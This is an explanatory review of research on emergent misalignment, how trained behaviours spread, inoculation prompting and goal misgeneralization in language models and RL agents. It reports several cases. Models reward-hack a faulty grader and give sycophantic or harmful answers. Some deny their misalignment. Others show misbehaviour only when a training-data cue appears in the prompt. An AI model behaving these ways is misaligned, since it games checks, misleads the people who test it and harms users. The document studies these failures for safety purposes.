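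However, removing them also stopped the model from giving the bad advice in its training data. Its score for this narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The experiment therefore doesn't show that one can prevent the spread to unrelated behaviour while keeping the narrow behaviour. It may only show that a model can't learn to act as a reckless adviser if it can't represent one.

When Nadaf instead removed the directions after the harmful fine-tuning, misalignment fell by only about a third. The study covers one model, which had already been instruction-tuned, so its results can't show whether the directions come from pretraining or post-training.

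### Why the general solution is easier to learn

Neither account fully explains why training doesn't produce a model that gives bad medical advice but is otherwise unchanged. Such a model would fit the training data, and Soligo and colleagues showed that it can exist. They then compared it with the broadly misaligned model that ordinary fine-tuning produces.

The researchers trained the narrow model by adding a loss term that penalized KL divergence from the original model on questions outside medicine. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. Mixing in good advice on other subjects worked much less well. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, and below that fraction it learned neither the bad medical advice nor the broad misalignment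 well. A lack of good examples from other fields therefore can't fully explain the broad misalignment.

They compared the narrow and general solutions on two measures.

**Efficiency** is how much a solution lowers the training loss for a given size of change to the model. The researchers scaled each learned change up and down and recorded the loss at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller change.

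**Stability** is how well a solution withstands disturbance. If x is the learned change, they replaced it with

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;x + \varepsilon\,y,$$

where y is random noise at right angles to x and ε sets the amount of noise. The training loss rose faster for the narrow solution at every noise level. The narrow solution also didn't last without the penalty. When the researchers removed it and went on training with the same medical data, the model became broadly misaligned.

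One possible reason is that the narrow solution has to include a condition, "be harmful if the question is medical", which the model can fail to apply correctly. Suppose the general model gives each bad answer a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 0.51 nats. The narrow model gives 0.7 when it recognizes a medical question, but it misses 5% of them and gives those bad answers a probability of only 0.01. Its average probability is higher, at about 0.67, but so is its loss, at 0.57 nats, because a few confident failures add a lot to the log loss. However, language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, which weakens this explanation. The general solution's advantage has been measured, but the reason for it is less certain.

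Zhang and colleagues looked for better solutions by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. No run produced a model that behaved meaningfully better on general questions while fitting the training data equally well. In most of their experiments, models that fitted the harmful data better were also more misaligned. Changing the schedule is a weak way to search for a narrow solution, but the result is consistent with the finding that training doesn't produce one by itself.

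The stability and efficiency measurements are compatible with the other two accounts. A general change could be efficient because the model already has features for villains from pretraining, and it could have learned those features because they help predict what villains write. Soligo and colleagues found that the general direction also has more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. It is still unclear why so many kinds of bad behaviour share one efficient representation.

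### How much one misalignment rate can show

In most of these studies, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Many studies use only the original eight questions.

The judges are imperfect. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, scored 200 answers by hand and found a correlation of 0.60 with their judge's scores. That is high enough to detect large differences between models but not to confirm small ones.

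Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a more detailed test called EMERGE. It has 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, such as deception, sycophancy and discrimination, and it excludes items from the same field as the training data. For each behaviour, it compares the rate before fine-tuning, r, with the rate afterwards, r′:

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

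This expresses the increase as a share of the largest possible increase. A rise from 0% to 20% and a rise from 50% to 60% both give 0.2.

The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each. Twelve of the datasets had a matched control with the same prompts but good answers, and models trained on the controls showed almost no shift. Vetter and colleagues found a similar result in four models. Training on harmful advice led to misalignment rates of 17–35%, compared with at most 0.42% for good advice. The basic claim that narrow training on bad answers can make a model behave badly on other subjects has therefore held up under much better controls than those in the first experiment.

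This isn't true of every model. Qwen3.8-27B had an average shift of only 0.001. Domingues and colleagues trained all the models with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. In Qwen3.8-27B, LoRA reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers, which may be why so little changed. Ministral-3-14B had the largest shift, 0.565, but it also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be due to reduced ability.

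The rate on the usual eight questions was a reasonable measure of how much a model had changed. Across the 104 combinations of model and dataset, it had a correlation of 0.84 with the average shift in EMERGE. But it was a poor indicator of which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

A rate of zero on the eight questions could also be misleading. Fine-tuning on insecure code, the original and best-known case of emergent misalignment, produced an average rate of 0.00 across the open models, yet it raised discrimination by 0.18.

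### Is there one evil persona?

Wang and colleagues found that models trained on different harmful datasets were misaligned in different ways, which suggests that the datasets did not all select the same malicious character. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of misalignment in any fine-tuned model.

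In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether misaligned models also describe themselves as misaligned. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six datasets and asked each resulting model 350 questions, ten times each. They also showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more, repeating this 150 times.

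| Training data | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten | Description chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, bad medical or extreme-sports advice | 87–93% | Misaligned in 96–100% of trials |
| Insecure code | 65% | Aligned every time |
| Bad security advice | 97% | Aligned every time |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | Aligned every time |

The models also differed in which answers they identified as their own. When choosing between its own answer and an alternative, the insecure-code model picked its harmless answers 97% of the time but its very harmful answers only 14% of the time. The financial-advice model picked its very harmful answers 99% of the time.

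A malicious character might lie about being malicious, so these results don't rule out the character account. But the account needs to predict whether a given set of training data will produce a character that admits to being malicious or one that denies it, and so far it doesn't. The results also show that a model's description of itself can't be used as a general safety test, because the models trained on bad security and legal advice would have passed even though they were among the most harmful of the six.

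Li and colleagues found another way in which the effect of fine-tuning differs from a simple change of character. Fine-tuned models gave harmful answers most often on prompts that resembled the training data, while models instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. When the researchers converted harmful datasets from advice or chat into code, or from code into advice, while keeping the content the same, the misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average across the models and datasets they tested.

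Costa and Vicente propose that harmful training also damages a model's general ability to play characters. They had models answer 30 questions about morality on a six-point scale while playing each of 100 characters. GPT-4o gave one of the two most extreme answers 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent.

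This evidence partly supports the intuition about erosion. Much of the inconsistency also appeared after harmless training, so some of the damage comes from fine-tuning in general. But training on insecure code did more damage, and there was no detectable loss of general knowledge. A model could both shift towards a worse character and become worse at portraying characters.

Researchers also disagree about the directions inside the network. Soligo and colleagues report that models trained on different harmful datasets converge on the same direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues found that this holds for datasets with a similar format. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, but the similarity for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04.

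Removing the medical-advice model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3%. This contradicts the claim that a single direction works for every dataset, though the evidence that internal features can drive misalignment remains strong. A developer who removed a direction found in one model could make misalignment worse in another.

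### How easily misalignment reverses

The most hopeful early finding was that emergent misalignment is easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code. About 120 examples were enough to reduce its misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of good health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the score to 0.5%.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested recovery from misalignment by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. The first round of bad advice caused misalignment, as in earlier work. Just 40 examples of good advice sharply reduced it, and the second round of bad advice did not bring it back. Taken at face value, these results suggest that a little good training removed the misalignment and prevented it from returning.

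They then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. Rao and colleagues conclude that both misalignment and recovery are highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. However, their length test is mainly evidence about recovery, and they did reproduce the original misalignment. They also found that sudden changes in the fine-tuned weights, which earlier researchers had linked to the start of misalignment, did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

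Claims of a quick cure therefore need a check for length, though this doesn't refute the result on GPT-4o, which involved a different model and different data. Some misalignment may also remain after treatment even when the measured rate is low. Nadaf edited the weights of a misaligned model to remove the persona directions, and found that adding them back at the same strength as before restored the behaviour. Wang and colleagues also saw signs of incomplete recovery. The model they had retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one they had retrained on secure code, so the health advice seems to have suppressed the broader misalignment without fully reversing the original fine-tuning.

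## Predicting how far a trained behaviour spreads

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for writing in a "Nerdy" style, a personality that ChatGPT users could select. Selecting it added a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that told the model to be a playful and wise mentor. OpenAI applied the reward only when this prompt was present, but the model also began mentioning goblins more often without the prompt.

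Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, and increased by more with GPT-5.4. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI compared training responses to the same task and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin". As training increased these mentions under the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same relative proportion in responses without that prompt.

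A behaviour can increase by the same proportion in two contexts but by very different absolute amounts. Suppose the model mentions goblins in 10% of Nerdy responses and 0.13% of others. If both rates double, the first rises by 10 percentage points and the second by only 0.13.

The habit of mentioning goblins could have transferred directly between prompts, because the same weights produce every response and an update that makes goblins more likely under one prompt can make them more likely under others. It could also have spread through the training data. Developers reuse model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so the next model can learn to imitate responses that mention goblins. OpenAI found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with an excess of references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

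The rise during reinforcement learning is evidence of direct transfer, since examples from earlier fine-tuning would mainly affect the starting level. Reused outputs more naturally explain GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4. OpenAI didn't report how much direct transfer and reused outputs each contributed. It removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI also added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool, Codex.

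### Distance from the default persona

Some trained behaviours appear only with the prompt used in training, while others spread to other prompts. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference by proposing that the Assistant, the model's default persona, also influences what the model does in other roles. Training in a context that evokes the Assistant would then change something that all the roles share, while training in a context that evokes a very different character would mostly change that character.

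After being fine-tuned to accept harmful requests with no system prompt, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, accepted all of them. A system prompt telling it to refuse such requests only partly overrode this new default, reducing the acceptance rate to 26.2%. The original model accepted none under the same prompt.

To measure spread, let B(s) be how often a model shows a behaviour under system prompt s, after training under the prompt s_tr. The narrowness of the behaviour is

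$$\Delta(s_{\mathrm{tr}}) = B(s_{\mathrm{tr}}) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} B(s),$$

where S is a set of other prompts that don't ask for the behaviour. If a model mentions goblins in 60% of responses under the training prompt and 5% on average elsewhere, the narrowness is 55 points. A value near zero means that the behaviour appears about equally everywhere, provided the model learned it at all.

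Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, confirming users' wrong answers to maths problems, and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). They used 15 system prompts for each behaviour, including "You are a helpful assistant", descriptions of an angel and an amnesiac, and a string of random characters. This gave 120 fine-tuned models.

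Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each system prompt moved the model from its default persona. They averaged the model's activations over 10,000 web texts, with and without the prompt, and calculated the cosine distance between the two averages in the middle layers. The method is related to persona vectors but describes a whole context instead of one trait.

A trained behaviour spread less widely the further its training context was from the default persona. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, so distance accounted for about half of the variation in spread in Qwen and about a third in Llama. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend using distance to rank training contexts, not to estimate how far a given behaviour will spread.

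They also looked for the difference inside the networks by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's, one layer at a time. They did this either on the system prompt or on the tokens that introduce the assistant's reply, which are the same in every context. Narrow behaviours depended more on the system prompt, and broad ones on the shared tokens. In a model trained under "You are a helpful assistant", restoring the original activations on the shared tokens at a single layer cut reward hacking from 72% to 46%.

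A correlation doesn't show that distance causes narrowness, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance. They trained the model to respond to 8,000 web texts under the prompt "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human" as it would with no system prompt. This reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. They then trained the target behaviours under the mentor prompt. As a control, they repeated the procedure after aligning two unrelated personas with each other.

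| Behaviour trained under the mentor prompt | Narrowness with no alignment | After aligning the mentor with the default | After the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblin mentions | 61.9 | 51.3 | 62.4 |
| Sycophancy | 26.0 | 5.6 | 16.9 |
| Reward hacking | 18.5 | −0.1 | 26.0 |

Reward hacking and sycophancy spread much further after the mentor persona moved towards the default. The goblin result is weaker evidence, because the change was only about ten points and the control alone shifted the other two behaviours by seven to nine. The experiment also has a simpler reading, in which the model has learned to treat the mentor prompt as though it were no prompt, so what it learns under one should appear under the other. This reading supports the idea that behaviour spreads between contexts the model treats alike, but not necessarily that one default persona sits above all the others.

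### Does this explain the goblins?

The mentor prompt is the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, so the goblin row is almost a direct test of the case. Goblin training under this prompt stayed narrow, by 61.9 points, so the test at first appears to fail.

Earlier training could account for the discrepancy. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on goblins with no system prompt, then again under a persona prompt. Averaged over three persona prompts, narrowness was 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 when the model was trained only under the persona prompt. Much of this drop came from the first round, after which the model already produced goblins in 46.4% of responses under other prompts. But the second round raised that figure to 68.0%, although the same training without the first round led to goblins in only 0.4% of responses under other prompts.

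OpenAI's models had been through many rounds of training. If mentions of goblins had already entered their general fine-tuning data, the behaviour rewarded under the Nerdy prompt could have spread more easily, and the two routes would have reinforced each other. This is a guess, as nobody has published a test of it on OpenAI's models.

The discrepancy may also be smaller than it looks, because the two sources measure spread differently. With rates of 10% and 0.13%, as in the example above, narrowness would be almost 10 points, nearly as high as it could be. By that measure, the goblin mentions mostly stayed where OpenAI had rewarded them. The small amount of spread was still enough to notice in a product with so many users.

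### Holding the default persona in place

If fine-tuning spreads by changing the default persona, a developer could try to keep that persona fixed. Zhao and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here f₀ is the original model, f_θ is the model in training, and both answer the request x with no system prompt. The task loss still uses the training prompt. Soligo and colleagues had used a similar penalty to keep training on bad medical advice from affecting a model's answers on other subjects.

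When Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty cut the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%. The rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. The penalty applied only when there was no system prompt, but it also reduced goblin mentions under personas, as the theory predicts.

The effect was larger in reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B was trained on programming problems with a faulty grader, which gave full marks to any response that defined its own test function, as long as the function ran without an error. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model exploited this flaw in 42–55% of responses across four system prompts, including 53.6% under a prompt instructing it not to. With a version of the penalty adapted for reinforcement learning, the rate was at most 0.2% under all four prompts.

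Accuracy was 43–45%, about the same as after ordinary reinforcement learning. A standard penalty, which discourages the model from changing under the training prompt itself, also eliminated the hacking, but accuracy was only 39–42%. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

Hacking also disappeared under the training prompt, which is odd because the new penalty didn't apply there. Supervised examples had taught the goblin habit under that prompt despite the penalty. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can strengthen an exploit only after the model has tried it, and that the penalty makes the model less likely to try. If so, the penalty in this experiment prevented hacking rather than confining it to the training prompt. The experiment covers only one small model and one loophole.

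### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also influence how far a behaviour spreads without changing the loss. In the insecure-code experiment, training on the same kind of code caused almost no misalignment when the user had asked for it. Inoculation prompting uses this effect. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, leaves the responses unchanged, and removes the request after training.

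Two teams were testing this at the same time and published papers called *Inoculation Prompting* in October 2025. In one of them, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on solutions to maths problems, which they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered other questions in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model wrote Spanish in ordinary letters.

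The log loss suggests why this works. A model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, the gradient that raises its score has size 1 − p. Suppose a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 after a question in English, so the gradient is 0.99. If the instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 0.95, the gradient falls to 0.05, about a twentieth as large. Training then does little to make the model more likely to speak Spanish, but it still teaches the model the capitals.

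The persona selection model leads to the same expectation, because following an instruction to write in Spanish is not evidence about which language an assistant prefers.

Tan and colleagues tested whether inoculation depends on what the model predicts from the prompt. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated against Spanish about as well as the explicit instruction to speak Spanish did. The prompt "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals, so the evidence is a little uneven.

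With the same method, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment for three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking and, surprisingly, unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset. A control instruction that mentioned writing code, but not errors in it, didn't help.

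Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at whether models still learn the useful part of the data. One of their tests was an ordinary classification task, in which Llama 3 8B scored restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on mentions of ambiance would do badly. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance score higher recovered most of the lost accuracy. A spam filter whose only input is 57 numbers can't be given such an instruction.

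In another test, they trained Qwen 2 7B only on programming solutions that passed the visible test case by cheating. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote more correct programs than it had before training, probably because it had learned the required format and how to follow instructions.

Wichers and colleagues also found that prompts that draw out more of the bad behaviour before training tend to inoculate better, which gives a way to choose a prompt. The correlations were 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, Qwen 2 7B didn't follow the instructions before training, so the test couldn't distinguish good prompts from bad ones.

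Small changes in the wording of an inoculation prompt can make a large difference to how well it works. For sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Tan and colleagues found that "malicious" protected better than "evil". They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on number lists written by a model instructed to love owls, which made it name owls as its favourite animal more often. An inoculation prompt about hating owls prevented this but one about loving birds didn't, which an explanation based only on the prompt's meaning wouldn't predict.

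The method requires a developer to know which behaviour to ask for. Early results from Wichers and colleagues suggest that its effect weakens with longer training. It also made two of the six models they tested more willing to misbehave on request.

### Misbehaviour that stays in some contexts

Tan and colleagues noticed that certain system prompts, including "You write secure code", could still bring out misalignment in inoculated models. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with several ways of preventing emergent misalignment. The models did well on the usual questions but gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained a cue from the training data.

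| Training | Usual questions | Questions with a cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | Answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near zero | 0.41% | Answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% | The answer is for a class |

The last row qualifies the finding that requested code is harmless, although GPT-4o showed almost no such effect (0.3%). The middle row is more encouraging, because only a very small effect remained after later training on harmless chats.

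Cues don't have to involve code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

In inoculated models, the inoculation prompt itself becomes a cue for the trained behaviour. One dataset had 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, and every question included the same unusual formatting instruction. After training on it, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in that format. Inoculating with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this when the model was tested without a system prompt. But the rate was close to 100% when the model was tested with the inoculation prompt, and still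 substantial with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A different inoculation prompt worked better, and only very similar prompts brought the behaviour back.

The models in these experiments were mostly trained on responses they had not written, but Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own responses. To approximate that setting, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt and then fine-tuned it on them. When tested with the same prompt, it gave misaligned answers to the usual questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's false answers. Prompts that merely resembled the inoculation prompt no longer had any effect. Training on its own responses also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

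Zhao and colleagues found that inoculation worked only partly in actual reinforcement learning with the faulty grader. The model still cheated in 23% of responses with no system prompt and in 39–45% under the other three prompts, with large differences between runs.

In the terms of the Persona Hierarchy Model, dilution and inoculation make a bad behaviour narrower without necessarily removing it. That can still be worthwhile, since most users will never send the cue that triggers it. But a test without the cue can miss the behaviour, as with the trigger in the insecure-code work. Tests should therefore include prompts that imitate the format, subject and instructions of any suspicious training data.

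### A line that carries over from classification

A result about classifiers is useful for predicting how far behaviour spreads from one subject to another. In 2021, Miller and colleagues compared classifiers' accuracy on familiar and new kinds of data. When the two accuracies were plotted against each other after a probit transform, the classifiers fell close to a straight line. Changing the architecture, regularization, training time or amount of data mostly moved a classifier along that line.

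The probit transform, Φ⁻¹, converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. This stretches the ends of the scale, where gaining one percentage point is usually harder than in the middle.

D'Amour and colleagues found that accuracy on clean images barely predicted accuracy on corrupted ones, but their 50 classifiers had almost identical accuracy on clean images. This finding is consistent with the line, which can fit models that range from poor to excellent even if it doesn't help much to predict the differences between models with similar clean accuracy.

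Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found the same kind of line for the behaviour of fine-tuned language models. If p_in is the rate of a behaviour on the subject used for training and p_out is its rate on another subject, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\mathrm{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\mathrm{in}}).$$

The intercept α and slope β depend on the two subjects. For example, if α is −0.5 and β is 0.6, a training rate of 50% (0 after the transform) gives −0.5, which corresponds to a rate of about 31%. A training rate of 84% (about 1 after the transform) gives about 0.1, or 54%.

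| Rate on the training subject | Predicted rate on the other subject |
|---|---|
| 16% | 14% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 84% | 54% |
| 98% | 77% |

Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including one that isn't a transformer, to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports. They tested each version on five other subjects, such as cooking and home repairs. They also trained models to give sycophantic legal advice and tested those on four other subjects. For each of the 14 pairs of training and test subjects, a single line fitted all five models with an R² of at least 0.9.

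The usual ways of restraining fine-tuning hardly changed the slope. For Qwen2.5-14B, varying the weight decay, which penalizes large weights, or using LoRA instead of training all the weights changed it by at most 0.13. In the example above, a lower learning rate might reduce unsafe advice elsewhere from 54% to 31%, but only by also reducing the trained behaviour from 84% to 50%, so what the model did learn would spread about as far.

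The learning rates in the study covered six orders of magnitude, so the models ranged from unchanged to thoroughly retrained. Over such a wide range, both rates were bound to rise together, which made a good fit easy to get. To test the lines on results they had not been fitted to, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted each line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice, and the typical error was about ten percentage points for both.

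In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line predicted worse than always guessing the model's average, giving a negative R². The lowest R², −6.81, was for OLMo-3-7B's cooking advice after training on extreme sports, a test in which the rates varied little.

The rates also depend on which test is used. Of the same 547,156 responses, 25.4% were unsafe by the study's own test, but only 4.3% were misaligned by the older test for emergent misalignment. In the pair of subjects that Mukherjee and colleagues checked, each test's scores still lay close to a line. A developer can therefore use either test, but shouldn't apply a line fitted to one test's rates to rates from the other.

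To use the method, a developer first has to fine-tune some models and measure both subjects. The line can't predict the effect on an untested subject, and a line fitted to plain questions can't predict the effect of a cue like the fishing trip. A developer can measure distance from the default persona before any fine-tuning, but this only ranks contexts. Researchers have also begun training models to forecast their own answers after fine-tuning on a given dataset. So far this has worked mainly for kinds of spread that a person could also have guessed.

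### Training only the later layers

Changing which layers are trainable did alter the slope for unsafe advice. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers at a time. After training on medical advice, the slope for advice on home repairs was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Training the last three layers gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of subjects for unsafe advice.

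A lower slope doesn't guarantee less spread, because the intercept may differ too, so Mukherjee and colleagues also compared models whose rates of the trained behaviour were within two percentage points of each other. Training the last layers instead of the first lowered unsafe advice on other subjects by a median of only 2 points, but many of these models had hardly learned the behaviour. Among those that gave unsafe advice on the training subject at least half the time, the median reduction was 28 points.

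Sycophancy was about as common on new subjects as on the training subject, whichever layers were trained. The choice of layers did matter for answering questions about Wikipedia passages, a task unrelated to personas. Training the later layers again gave lower slopes on other kinds of text and other languages, which is a drawback here because developers would want this skill to spread.

The reason is unclear. If later layers simply had less influence on general behaviour, steering the model along an "unsafe" direction should show a similar pattern. But steering had the strongest effect in the middle layers, and its slope showed no consistent trend with depth.

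## What goals a model carries into new situations

A spam filter may mislabel unfamiliar mail, and its builder sees lower accuracy. A system that acts over many steps can also fail by keeping its skills but using them for the wrong purpose. This is called goal misgeneralization. In new situations, the system competently pursues an unintended goal that coincided with the intended one in training.

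### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a simple video game, to demonstrate the problem. The player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. They trained a network by reinforcement learning on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

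The trained agent reliably reached the coin on levels of this kind. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and crossed obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for collecting coins. But "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same reward on every training level, so the intended goal was again non-identifiable from the training data.

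The score on the new levels is little help in working out what went wrong. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, a network trained in the same way collected the coin in 59.13% of the levels with randomly placed coins. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only mean that the trained network was better at staying alive. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and then made the coin invisible. The network earned almost the same reward as when the coin was visible, so it had mostly been hitting coins by accident.

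More varied training helped. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, Langosco and colleagues' network pursued the coin much more consistently. Training had to vary more in a maze game where the network had to find a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the network learned to go to the corner. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the network still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

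The unintended goal can also be a useful step towards the intended one. In another game, the network earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the network still collected all the keys before opening the last chests. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its on-screen inventory.

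Sometimes the training data doesn't even determine which behaviour is right. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the designer cared about shape, and the rewards in training would have been the same if the designer had cared about colour.

### What counts as a goal

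A network that runs to the right may have no internal representation of a goal, so both teams defined goals by behaviour. Shah and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a little prompting or fine-tuning would make it do the task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model is capable of the intended task in the new situation but its behaviour there fits a different task.

Langosco and colleagues used probabilities. Take a path τ through an environment and compare two explanations of it. The first is that an agent was pursuing some reward R. The second is that a "device" d was reacting to its surroundings by fixed rules:

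$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here η(R) and η(d) are prior probabilities. If the system earns little reward but the agent explanation is more probable, its goal has misgeneralized. The researchers tested this on paths they constructed on a small grid. For paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location, the average negative log-probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, which corresponds to odds of about eight million to one in favor of the agent explanation. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the device explanation fit slightly better, with an average of 69 compared with 72 under the agent explanation. The calculation is impractical in large environments, but it shows that the distinction between losing a skill and misdirecting it can be exact.

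Shah and colleagues point out that familiar errors in image classification fit the same description. One classifier had seen wolves only in snowy photographs, and it labelled any animal in snow a wolf. Another was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. One can call these systems competent detectors of snow and rulers, but the word "goal" adds little when a system only outputs one label.

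The goal a model carries into a new situation matters more when its actions build on one another. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world. In training, a partner that knew the order often led the way, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a partner that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent followed it too. It still steered skilfully around obstacles, but it kept incurring penalties and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

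Better skills can therefore make the outcome worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a model of how the world works and a model of what is rewarding. If its model of what is rewarding is biased, improving its model of the world makes it more effective at reaching the wrong outcome. A spam filter doesn't have this problem, because getting better at recognizing spam doesn't give it new ways to do damage.

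These examples don't show how common the problem is, since researchers designed many of them to produce it. The agent that followed its partner is an exception, because its developers had built it for a different study and the failure appeared there.

### Early examples in language models

Shah and colleagues also found a case that involved no reinforcement learning. They prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluated expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had two unknown variables, and the computer asked for their values before answering. Gopher then did well on expressions with one or three unknowns, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?"

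The prompt began with instructions to give the value once all the variables were known, but the examples fitted the rule "ask at least one question first" equally well. No weights changed, so a model can pick up an unintended goal from its context as well as from training.

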